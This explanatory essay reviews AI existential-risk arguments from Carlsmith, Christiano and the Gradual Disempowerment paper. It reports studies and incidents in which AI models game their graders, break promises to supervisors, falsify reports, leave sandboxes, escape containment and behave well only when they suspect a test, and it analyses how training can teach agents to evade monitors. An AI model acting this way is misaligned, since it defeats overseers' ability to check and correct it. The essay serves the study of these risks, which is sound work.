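Carlsmith asks how likely it is that advanced AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. He divides the question into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

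| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: they have strong reasons to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty: systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Damage: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
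| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

Carlsmith puts difficulty at 40%, which may look low to readers of Yudkowsky and Soares. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, whatever the circumstances, but developers need only one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets. A bank clerk who would steal ten million pounds is safe in practice if given only petty cash to handle. Developers can therefore limit what a system can do and where they use it, as well as its goals. Carlsmith also thinks that training hard against any visible power-seeking might help a lot. A system could hide its intentions, but only if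 it cared about what happened after its release and had enough to gain by waiting. Developers would also be looking out for this.

The damage premise sets its threshold at a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gives this premise a 35% chance of being false, largely because he expects smaller failures to come first and make people more cautious. Disempowerment would go much further than a trillion dollars of damage. By one estimate he cites, Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and the country's institutions survived.

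The last premise might fail if very intelligent AI came to see what was truly valuable and governed well. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence brings such insight. A machine programmed to lose at chess will not see the merits of winning just because it is made cleverer. He adds that humans may one day be right to share power with AI, but they should do so on purpose.

Carlsmith's argument requires much weaker assumptions than Yudkowsky and Soares's. In his version, AI systems end up with the power, but they can be many systems with different aims, because he counts their effects in aggregate. Their goals must lead them to seek power in some situations, but they don't have to be insatiable. The process could take decades, and the argument does not assume that a smarter opponent must win. Obedient AI would prevent this loss of control, as it would in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

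### What the multiplication leaves out

By December 2026 it is hard to doubt the premises on feasibility and incentives. Companies already sell models that plan and work for days. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that the model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of the company's own scale for hacking ability. If both premises are given a probability of 1, the calculation becomes 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%.

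But the other numbers should probably change. Carlsmith based his figure for difficulty partly on the thought that researchers might have fifty years to make progress, and they have had about five. An early arrival also leaves more than forty years before 2070 when the damage and disempowerment could happen. By his own reasoning, then, 10% is too low unless alignment research has gone better than he expected.

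Some people distrust the whole practice of multiplying the probabilities of separate premises. Yudkowsky describes a "multiple stage fallacy", in which an argument looks improbable because somebody has split it into many steps. People hesitate to call anything very likely, so each extra step lowers the overall probability. A forecaster who gives every premise 80% gets 26% with six premises and 11% with ten, whatever the subject.

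People also struggle to estimate a premise as if they already knew the earlier ones were true. If AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, developers would have misjudged their systems and governments would have failed to act on the warnings, so disempowerment would look more likely than it does today. If the damage premise is put at 80% and the disempowerment premise at 70%, with the first two premises still at 100%, the total probability is 21%.

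Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, whose product is again about 5%. He admits that this proves little, because he was already used to thinking in six. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that could happen even if a premise were false, for instance if there were no strong incentive to build such a system but someone built one out of scientific curiosity. When he tried pessimistic and optimistic values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, so the 5% is best read as the middle of a wide range.

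The opposite complaint is that the list has no step at which people recover. Carlsmith does discuss recovery at length. He imagines AI systems that steal money or seize infrastructure, after which people contain them, recall the products and pass new laws. Precedents include the United States building fewer reactors in response to nuclear accidents and countries largely refraining from cloning people. His figures for damage and disempowerment already allow for the possibility of recovery, so a seventh premise about failing to recover would count that possibility twice. The complaint is fairer against readers who use his list with their own numbers and don't consider recovery.

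Recovery could also fail. If AI is improving itself quickly, people have less time to learn from each accident. If safe methods make a system slower or more expensive, cautious developers fall behind reckless ones, and rivalry between states makes this worse. Some failures might stay hidden, because a system with long-term goals could behave well for years after its release.

### Christiano's two kinds of failure

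Carlsmith's premises give little idea of what a loss of control would be like to live through. Paul Christiano tried to describe this in *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano is one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the sort they rate highly. Both halves of the essay are about what happens when this kind of scoring shapes very capable systems.

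In one half of the scenario, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", AI becomes extremely good at improving whatever people can measure, and the measurements gradually stop reflecting what people wanted. This happens without any machine rebelling. For example, a police force can lower the number of reported burglaries by catching burglars or by making burglaries harder to report. Companies raise their profits by manipulating customers, and investors who want to do good pay advisers who convince them that they are doing it. People notice and correct the worst cases, but they need measurements to do that too. Eventually, human reasoning cannot compete with manipulation that keeps improving through trial and error.

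In the other half, the "bang", training tries out a vast number of possible systems and keeps those that score well. Some may seek influence for its own sake, and they would score well too, because good performance would help them gain it. Such systems would have reason to cooperate until a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack left people too weak to respond. A few would then stop behaving as expected, the disruption would give others an opportunity to do the same, and the failures would spread until nobody could reverse them.

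Carlsmith's premises fit only one of Christiano's two scenarios, the "bang," in which AI systems seek power. Carlsmith deliberately leaves out catastrophes in which AI does not seek power, so his estimate does not cover the other scenario, the "whimper."

Christiano has become more alarmed since then. He went on to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, which Geoffrey Hinton hosts annually in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant a world in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions, and in which Donald Trump would have no more chance of stopping them than a private citizen has of stopping the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people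 would die in the process.

Christiano's reason is close to the one he gave in 2019. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he worries training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

He was also pessimistic about recovery. In Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he describes an AI system that recruits human allies and sets people with conflicting aims against one another. If a government then tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether they were watching a rescue or an abuse of power. Carlsmith's hopes for recovery rest on accidents that alert everybody to the same danger. It is harder for accidents to do that if the public cannot agree on what happened.

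According to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), Christiano gives about a 10% chance of an AI takeover in the next year. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he puts the chance near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he also gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year.

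Together, the two one-year figures imply about a three in ten chance that such an AI would take over, compared with about one in ten from Carlsmith's last four premises. The comparison is rough, because an AI that can overthrow a government is far more capable than the minimum Carlsmith has in mind. Still, much of the gap between "above 10% by 2070" and "10% by next winter" comes from how soon Christiano expects very powerful systems. His claim that models learn to game their grading is easier to test than his predicted dates.

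### Does training produce goals that nobody intended?

Researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a "grader" would reward even numbers. The model reasoned about what the grader would reward and answered 4.

This is reward seeking, an AI system's tendency to pursue whatever its training process scores highly instead of what its users want. It differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a well-known program that learned to spin a boat in circles for points. The program was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a grader. A model that could cheat on a test but refrains only because it expects the grader to notice behaves exactly as an honest model would, yet it is seeking reward without hacking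 it.

That makes reward seeking hard to measure. A pupil who avoids copying because it is wrong looks the same as one who avoids it because the teacher is watching. One way to tell them apart is to convince both that the teacher likes copying and see who starts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this with AI models. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception.

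The researchers began with harmless matters of style. Python programmers, for example, can build a list with either a compact expression or a longer loop. The researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, including news articles, memos and training manuals, in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers the compact form and users prefer the loop. They then generated a second collection with the preferences reversed, trained one copy of a model on each collection, and gave both copies the same programming tasks.

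The measure is a simple difference:

gap = (rate of compact code when the grader likes it and users don't) − (rate of compact code when users like it and the grader doesn't)

The gap is positive if a model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with users. The grader and the users must want different things, because when the researchers told models about only one party's preference, the models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. Putting the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may not believe it or may take it for a test.

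For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, which make it easier to see changes in a habit that was already very common. A rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, from 49:1 to 99:1, though it is only one percentage point.

The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please either users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, but it means the method is not perfectly reliable.

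The main experiment used four snapshots from one long o3 training run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across fourteen sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional EU law, the model's preference between the two sides changed comparatively little. Training had therefore done more than make the model more responsive to authority in general.

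The researchers then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to finish the job. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finished work while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. In an early snapshot, the first copy broke its promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. In the late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%. A second task, in which the model is under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

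This is fairly direct evidence that training can instil a goal nobody chose, and that more training can strengthen it. It also answers some of the doubts about MIRI's analogy with evolution, because the researchers could watch the unwanted goal grow. But the snapshots had not been through the safety training that a commercial model gets, and the rise was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks but mixed in the other two. The effect may also not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no effect. This was a single course project on a different model, so it does not overturn the result for o3, but it does count against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward seeking.

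There are signs of it elsewhere, too. Højmark and colleagues tested a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a second model that Redwood trained the same way, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when it didn't mention one in writing.

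### Why more training might make it worse

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, offers a mathematical explanation of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that if developers make the training tasks more varied while using the same computing power, training will favour strategies that work across all the tasks, such as working out what the grader rewards.

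Suppose, for illustration, that a model goes through 10,000 rounds of training. If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick that suits that task has up to 10,000 chances to be rewarded. If the rounds are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, each special trick has only ten chances, while the habit of asking what the grader wants still has 10,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier and simpler model of the same process, suggests that even a very rare habit can become dominant in this way. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for this to happen.

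This is awkward for developers, because varied training also makes a model broadly useful. But the prediction is only about tendencies, and the same reasoning should apply to any trait that helps across many tasks, including good ones. OpenAI has reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic training scenarios improved models on a range of other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one small open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

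Penalties for bad behaviour can fail if too few violations are caught. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses what happens when a monitor catches only some of them. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and loses 2 if it is caught breaking a safety rule. It finishes half the time if it obeys the rule, for an average of 0.5 points, and 90% of the time if it breaks the rule. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, breaking the rule averages 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 points, so obeying the rule scores higher. If the monitor catches only 10%, breaking the rule averages 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points, and training will favour it.

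These figures are illustrative, but they show Baum's main worry, that more training can make an agent less safe by making it better at escaping notice. Bigger penalties help, since with a 10-point penalty the monitor would need to catch only about 4% of violations. Developers would still have to keep ahead of an agent that was also improving. Baum also doubts that separate alignment training is enough, because an agent that can tell it apart from ordinary work can learn to follow the rules only during that training.

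### Better scores from models that suspect a test

The alignment results for Anthropic's newest model are much more encouraging. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside it. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the new model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

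The large drop from 39% to 3.1% between two versions of a model fits Carlsmith's guess that training against visible misbehaviour can achieve a lot. It also counts against the simplest worry about scaling, that each more capable model is bound to behave worse than the last.

Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of other recent Claude models. In a separate trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, an early version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. The institute published that figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which concludes that the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee.

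A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave equally well in real use, but its behaviour in the test is weak evidence of that, and the evidence gets weaker the more easily the model can recognise tests. If a model considers the possibility of a test in 96 cases out of 100, only four remain in which it appeared not to, and even in those it may have suspected a test without saying so. Anthropic itself says that the suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

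Reward seeking would make this much worse. If a reward-seeking model can guess what an alignment test is for, it will do well whether or not the model is safe. The o3 experiment suggests a partial solution, since Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about the grader during training instead of staging a scenario that it could recognise as a test. But nobody can use this method on every behaviour of every model. The researchers also found that models sometimes recognised simpler tests of reward seeking and gave the answer they expected the testers to want.

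### OpenAI's two pauses

If tests before release are unreliable, more depends on how companies respond when something goes wrong. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026.

The August pause followed the evidence about Astra's hacking ability and a cyberattack that an AI model carried out, without authorisation, on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

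The company also admitted that it had not been monitoring every training run in which models used tools, and it extended monitoring to all such runs for models above a certain level of capability. Software now checks a model's internal activity for signs of trouble and alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within thirty minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Some of the monitoring relies on the reasoning that models write down as they work, which does not always reflect their aims accurately. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in this reasoning.

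These precautions proved inadequate about a month later, on 20 September, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

This time OpenAI made more basic changes. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that the company no longer lets its most advanced models reach the internet during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline substitute for the internet and explains that the company uses its strongest models to search for weaknesses in their own containment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes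 a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also now requires a review and a safety case before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before its release. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

These events look a lot like the small early failures that Carlsmith expected, and none came near causing a trillion dollars of damage. The response supports his view that people correct their mistakes. A company in a fierce commercial race twice stopped work on its most valuable products, at its own expense, and improved its safeguards each time.

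But Carlsmith also argued that a lasting correction has to address the causes of a failure, such as the difficulty of alignment and the pressure to deploy anyway. OpenAI began applying its alignment methods at more stages of training, but most of the measures it announced were for containment and monitoring, which make a badly aligned model less dangerous without making it better aligned. The September pause lasted eleven days, and OpenAI decided when to end it. That one company noticed and disclosed its failures also doesn't guarantee that every developer will.

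### Would a system that seeks reward also seek power?

The experiments found models that try to get high scores, while Carlsmith's argument is about AI that seeks power. Trying to get high scores does not usually make an agent dangerous.

Whether the two occur together depends partly on the system's ability. A weak system can get approval only by doing what its grader likes, but a much stronger one might be able to take over the grading, which Højmark and colleagues mention as an extreme case. It also depends on why the system wants approval. A system might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to protect a different goal, for example by avoiding retraining. In the second case, it would stop trying to please the grader once the grader could no longer affect it. The study cannot distinguish these motives, because both lead to the same behaviour while somebody is grading.

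For now somebody usually is, and people were able to stop OpenAI's training runs, even if the kill switch did not work as planned. Present systems can therefore have unintended goals without being out of control. Grading will become less reliable as models take on work that people cannot easily check. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but it is much harder to tell whether a ten-year business strategy is sound, or whether a new method for aligning AI will still hold when the next model is far more capable than its supervisors.

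Christiano expects that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But he told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the remaining hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves. This would leave the field's most important research to systems that may have learned to produce whatever looks convincing. If people could trust those systems to do the research honestly, a good part of the problem would already be solved.

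This evidence bears mainly on Carlsmith's difficulty premise. With feasibility and incentives at 100%, raising that premise from 40% to 60% because of the results on reward seeking gives an overall probability of about 15%, while lowering it to 20% by taking the scores of Mythos 5.2 at face value gives about 5%. Both are reasonable readings of what researchers know so far, and new measurements could narrow the range. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by Højmark and colleagues, recommends checking models for reward seeking throughout training. Their figures for o3 come from a single run of an older model without safety training, so the obvious next step is to repeat the measurement on newer models, before and after safety training.

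## Slow loss of human influence: the "Gradual Disempowerment" paper

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the future even if researchers learned to build AI that always did what its operator wanted, with no hidden goals and no interest in pleasing a grader. Jan Kulveit, of Charles University in Prague, and five co-authors published the paper in January 2025. A version for a leading machine-learning conference, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, followed later that year. Christiano's "whimper" is a forerunner, but he worried mainly about AI that improves the wrong measurements, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens to people once institutions can manage without them.

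### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them less visibly, because institutions need their labour, consent and attention. A mine owner who doesn't care about miners still needs them fit enough to work, and a newspaper needs readers to stay in business. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more than the first, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

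"Gradual Disempowerment" allows that existing institutions may be unjust, since states have enslaved and murdered many of the people they depended on. But even those states left some people with influence, and they eventually collapsed if they could not support basic human needs. If AI can do the work, fight the wars and staff the offices, a state could survive without meeting those needs or leaving anyone with influence.

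Obedient AI would not restore it, because each system can follow its instructions while the combined result drifts away from what people want.

### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues use the example of buying a coffee to show that ordinary people shape the economy as both workers and customers. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply the coffee for money, and the customer can buy it because somebody pays the customer to work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output has gone to paying for labour for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their power as workers and, without wages, their power as customers too.

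Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or washing clothes, and people moved on to other work. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may do both kinds of work, which would leave people with no obvious other work to move into. This is a strong assumption, and the economic argument fails if there are still large areas of work that only people can do or that customers insist people do.

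Wages may also be a poor warning sign. In a simplified model that the paper adapts from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a government watching average pay might not notice a problem until quite late.

Businesses have several reasons to replace human workers with AI. An AI system can work all night, and a company can copy it for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Human workers also come with minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, which have few equivalents for AI. Expectations also speed up the switch. A student who thinks AI will soon do all translation has less reason to train as a translator, and once there are fewer translators, companies have more reason to use AI.

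Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay prosperous or even get richer while their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, even though the society around them is rich and efficient.

Suppose an economy grows from 100 units to 2,000, and the part that ordinary people spend grows from 70 to 140. They can buy twice as much as before, but they direct 7% of the economy instead of 70%, which is relative disempowerment. Now suppose AI companies also want land and energy, and bid up the price of food and housing fourfold. People's 140 units buy half as much food and housing as their 70 did, and the poorest go without. This is absolute disempowerment, and it can happen without any change in anyone's intentions.

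People can disagree about whether relative disempowerment would be a catastrophe, since many pensioners live well without being in charge of anything. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss of potential because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chose. A more practical worry is that comfortable people without influence could do little if their living conditions worsened.

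### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues borrow a theory of culture that treats ideas and customs somewhat like living things that spread from host to host. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, as good recipes and farming methods do. Others are harmful, but a custom that ruins its community tends to disappear with it, which has limited how harmful they can be. For example, the Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and have almost none now.

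AI might remove that limit. If machines write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea can spread without benefiting people, or even without people being involved. AI could also test vast numbers of messages to find the ones people cannot resist. Societies learn to resist new dangers, as most people eventually learned to ignore spam, but learning takes time, and AI could shorten the time available.

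The paper's early example for its argument about culture is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the resulting text became training material for later models. Models from other companies will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say that the harm has been small and offer Sydney as an example of a pattern that machines reproduce easily. But companies now usually modify their products to keep Sydney from appearing, so the case is also an example of successful correction. Of the paper's three main arguments, the one about culture has the least evidence.

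Relative disempowerment in culture might resemble the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than their ancestors had, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Under absolute disempowerment, people could no longer follow or benefit from the culture around them, and movements run largely by AI might use them as a resource in disputes they barely understood.

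### The state

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Historians have argued that this need helped produce schools and voting rights, because a state that wanted skilled workers and willing recruits had to offer them something. Kulveit and colleagues cite *rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, as examples of what happens when the need is weaker. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less reason to listen to everyone else.

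Invented numbers make the mechanism easier to see. A government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from wages, through taxes on pay and on what workers buy. It is considering a ban on independent trade unions and newspapers. The ban would save the government money and trouble worth 10 units a year, but it would also provoke strikes and drive skilled people abroad, cutting the revenue from wages by a fifth. Later, AI does most of the work, total revenue has doubled, and the government considers the same ban again.

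| Invented figures, units a year | Most revenue from wages | Most revenue from AI profits |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | 80 | 20 |
| Revenue from AI profits | 0 | 160 |
| Other revenue | 20 | 20 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 200 |
| Cost of the ban (a fifth of wage revenue) | 16 | 4 |
| Benefit of the ban | 10 | 10 |
| Net gain to the government | −6 | +6 |

Even a selfish government leaves the unions and newspapers alone in the first case, but in the second it gains more than it loses by banning them, although citizens are just as angry. Banning them becomes worthwhile once revenue from wages falls below 50 units, well before people stop working altogether. The government also has less financial reason to fund education. A training programme that costs 10 units and raises revenue from wages by a fifth brings in 16 units in the first case and 4 in the second.

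Meanwhile, the AI companies gain the influence workers have lost. If the companies threatened to move a tenth of their business abroad, the government would stand to lose 16 units, as much as it once stood to lose by angering its entire workforce.

Revenue is only one reason governments heed citizens. Elected politicians want votes, and every government needs police officers and soldiers who will carry out its orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens these restraints too. Human soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who mistreats police officers' families risks losing the officers' support, but automated forces pose neither risk. Better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it starts. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones.

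Norway does not fit this argument well. It was already a stable democracy when oil made it rich, and it has remained one. Good institutions can evidently survive a change in the source of a country's income, at least while most citizens still work and people still staff the government. The rentier comparison is therefore better evidence about countries with weak institutions than about those with strong ones.

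### How one loss speeds another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that damage can spread between institutions through the same connections that people usually hope will let them restrain one another. If companies stop needing workers, for example, voters can ask the state to tax the companies, and if politicians neglect the voters, journalists can expose them. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. A company that gains by replacing people with AI can likewise spend part of the gain on lobbying and advertising, and the resulting rules may let it replace more people.

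A rescue can also move the problem somewhere else. Suppose the government in the example taxes AI profits and pays every citizen a generous income. This solves the economic problem, but citizens now depend on the government for their living, while the government hardly depends on them. It could threaten to stop the payments, and they would have no comparable threat. Laws against manipulative AI content have a similar drawback, since they give the state more say over what people can read.

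Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, reaches a related conclusion for different reasons. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that he wants governments to put full employment ahead of cash payments, and to use revenue from AI to create jobs in areas such as care and education. He argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for them. Publicly funded jobs may not preserve that bargaining power, because the government could stop funding them.

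People who own shares in AI companies, rather than relying on wages or the state, could still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. The aristocrats did not starve, however, so the precedent is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

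The paper's remedies include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation, and limits on what AI systems may own. The last is nearly the opposite of Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs property rights so that they have a stake in peace with humans. Kulveit and colleagues want such limits in order to keep economic power with humans, but they expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

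### Slow decline and sudden collapse

A catastrophe can build up slowly and still end abruptly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates *decisive* risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or permanent decline, from *accumulative* risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. A superintelligence that seizes the world's factories to make paperclips would be a decisive catastrophe. In an accumulative catastrophe, the trigger can be no larger than disruptions society has already survived, just as a rusting bridge can collapse under a lorry no heavier than those that crossed it before.

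Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake material has made it hard to know what is true. Criminals break into networks of household devices, and governments watch their citizens so closely that many no longer say what they think.

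Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have made people distrust official instructions, so governments struggle to restore order. Faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications get worse under the strain. Governments busy with their own emergencies cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

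Kulveit and colleagues describe a rather different danger from the perfect storm, although people often group the two. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, institutions can keep working, perhaps better than ever, but for purposes that have less and less to do with people, whereas in the perfect storm they break. Spare power lines and stronger banks would help against a perfect storm, but they would do nothing about gradual disempowerment and might even make an economy that had no need of people more durable.

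Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, so a critic can reasonably ask why this collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, and cites Covid-19 as a local crisis that soon disrupted the whole world. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but weaker evidence that recovery could become impossible, since most governments and markets kept functioning. The scenario includes much more detail about how things could go badly wrong everywhere at once than about why nobody could rebuild.

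Another objection is that so many interacting harms are too complicated to predict, but Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is a reason to monitor them. She would place the development of the most advanced AI under central international control, on the model of nuclear weapons, and have a network of separate bodies watch particular sectors and share what they find. For example, a banking regulator and an electricity regulator might each see a tolerable problem and realise only by comparing notes that one problem could set off the other.

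### Would people put up with it?

Both accounts describe societies that let the decline happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that all their feedback loops make matters worse. None works like a thermostat, which turns the heating off when the temperature rises. Jedlička expects organised resistance to slow the decline in a similar way, because people who lose their jobs or their freedom of choice interpret what is happening to them, find others in the same position and try to stop it.

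His view has some historical support. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than earlier victims of automation. Countries will also react differently. The European Union, with its stronger tradition of protecting workers, might absorb the shock better than the United States.

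He calls the most dramatic possibility a "social singularity", the point at which the mere expectation of extremely powerful AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology exists. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out false because it frightened people into preventing it.

Part of this criticism seems to me unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They do describe a force that corrects bad institutions. A state or company that ruins the people it depends on harms itself, and they argue that AI removes this force. But Jedlička is right that they lack a serious account of new opposition. Their main comment on revolt is that automated security forces could suppress it.

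The Luddites are an uncomfortable example for Jedlička because they lost, and he acknowledges that the direct effect of their revolt was short-lived. Later generations of factory workers did win higher pay and the vote, partly because the factories could not run without them. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers. If AI can do their jobs by the next morning, the employer loses little, and the strikers may only have shown that the company can manage without them.

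Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while companies and governments still need many people. Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment anyway, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. His argument is thus a reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it gives little reason to think disempowerment itself is less likely.

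### Would honest AI advisers prevent it?

If the AI systems in this scenario are aligned, people might expect them to help. An honest AI adviser could tell a citizen whether a proposed law would weaken her position. Millions of such advisers might detect a loss of influence long before any newspaper did, and help people negotiate agreements that would otherwise take years. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests fast enough to keep up with an AI-driven economy.

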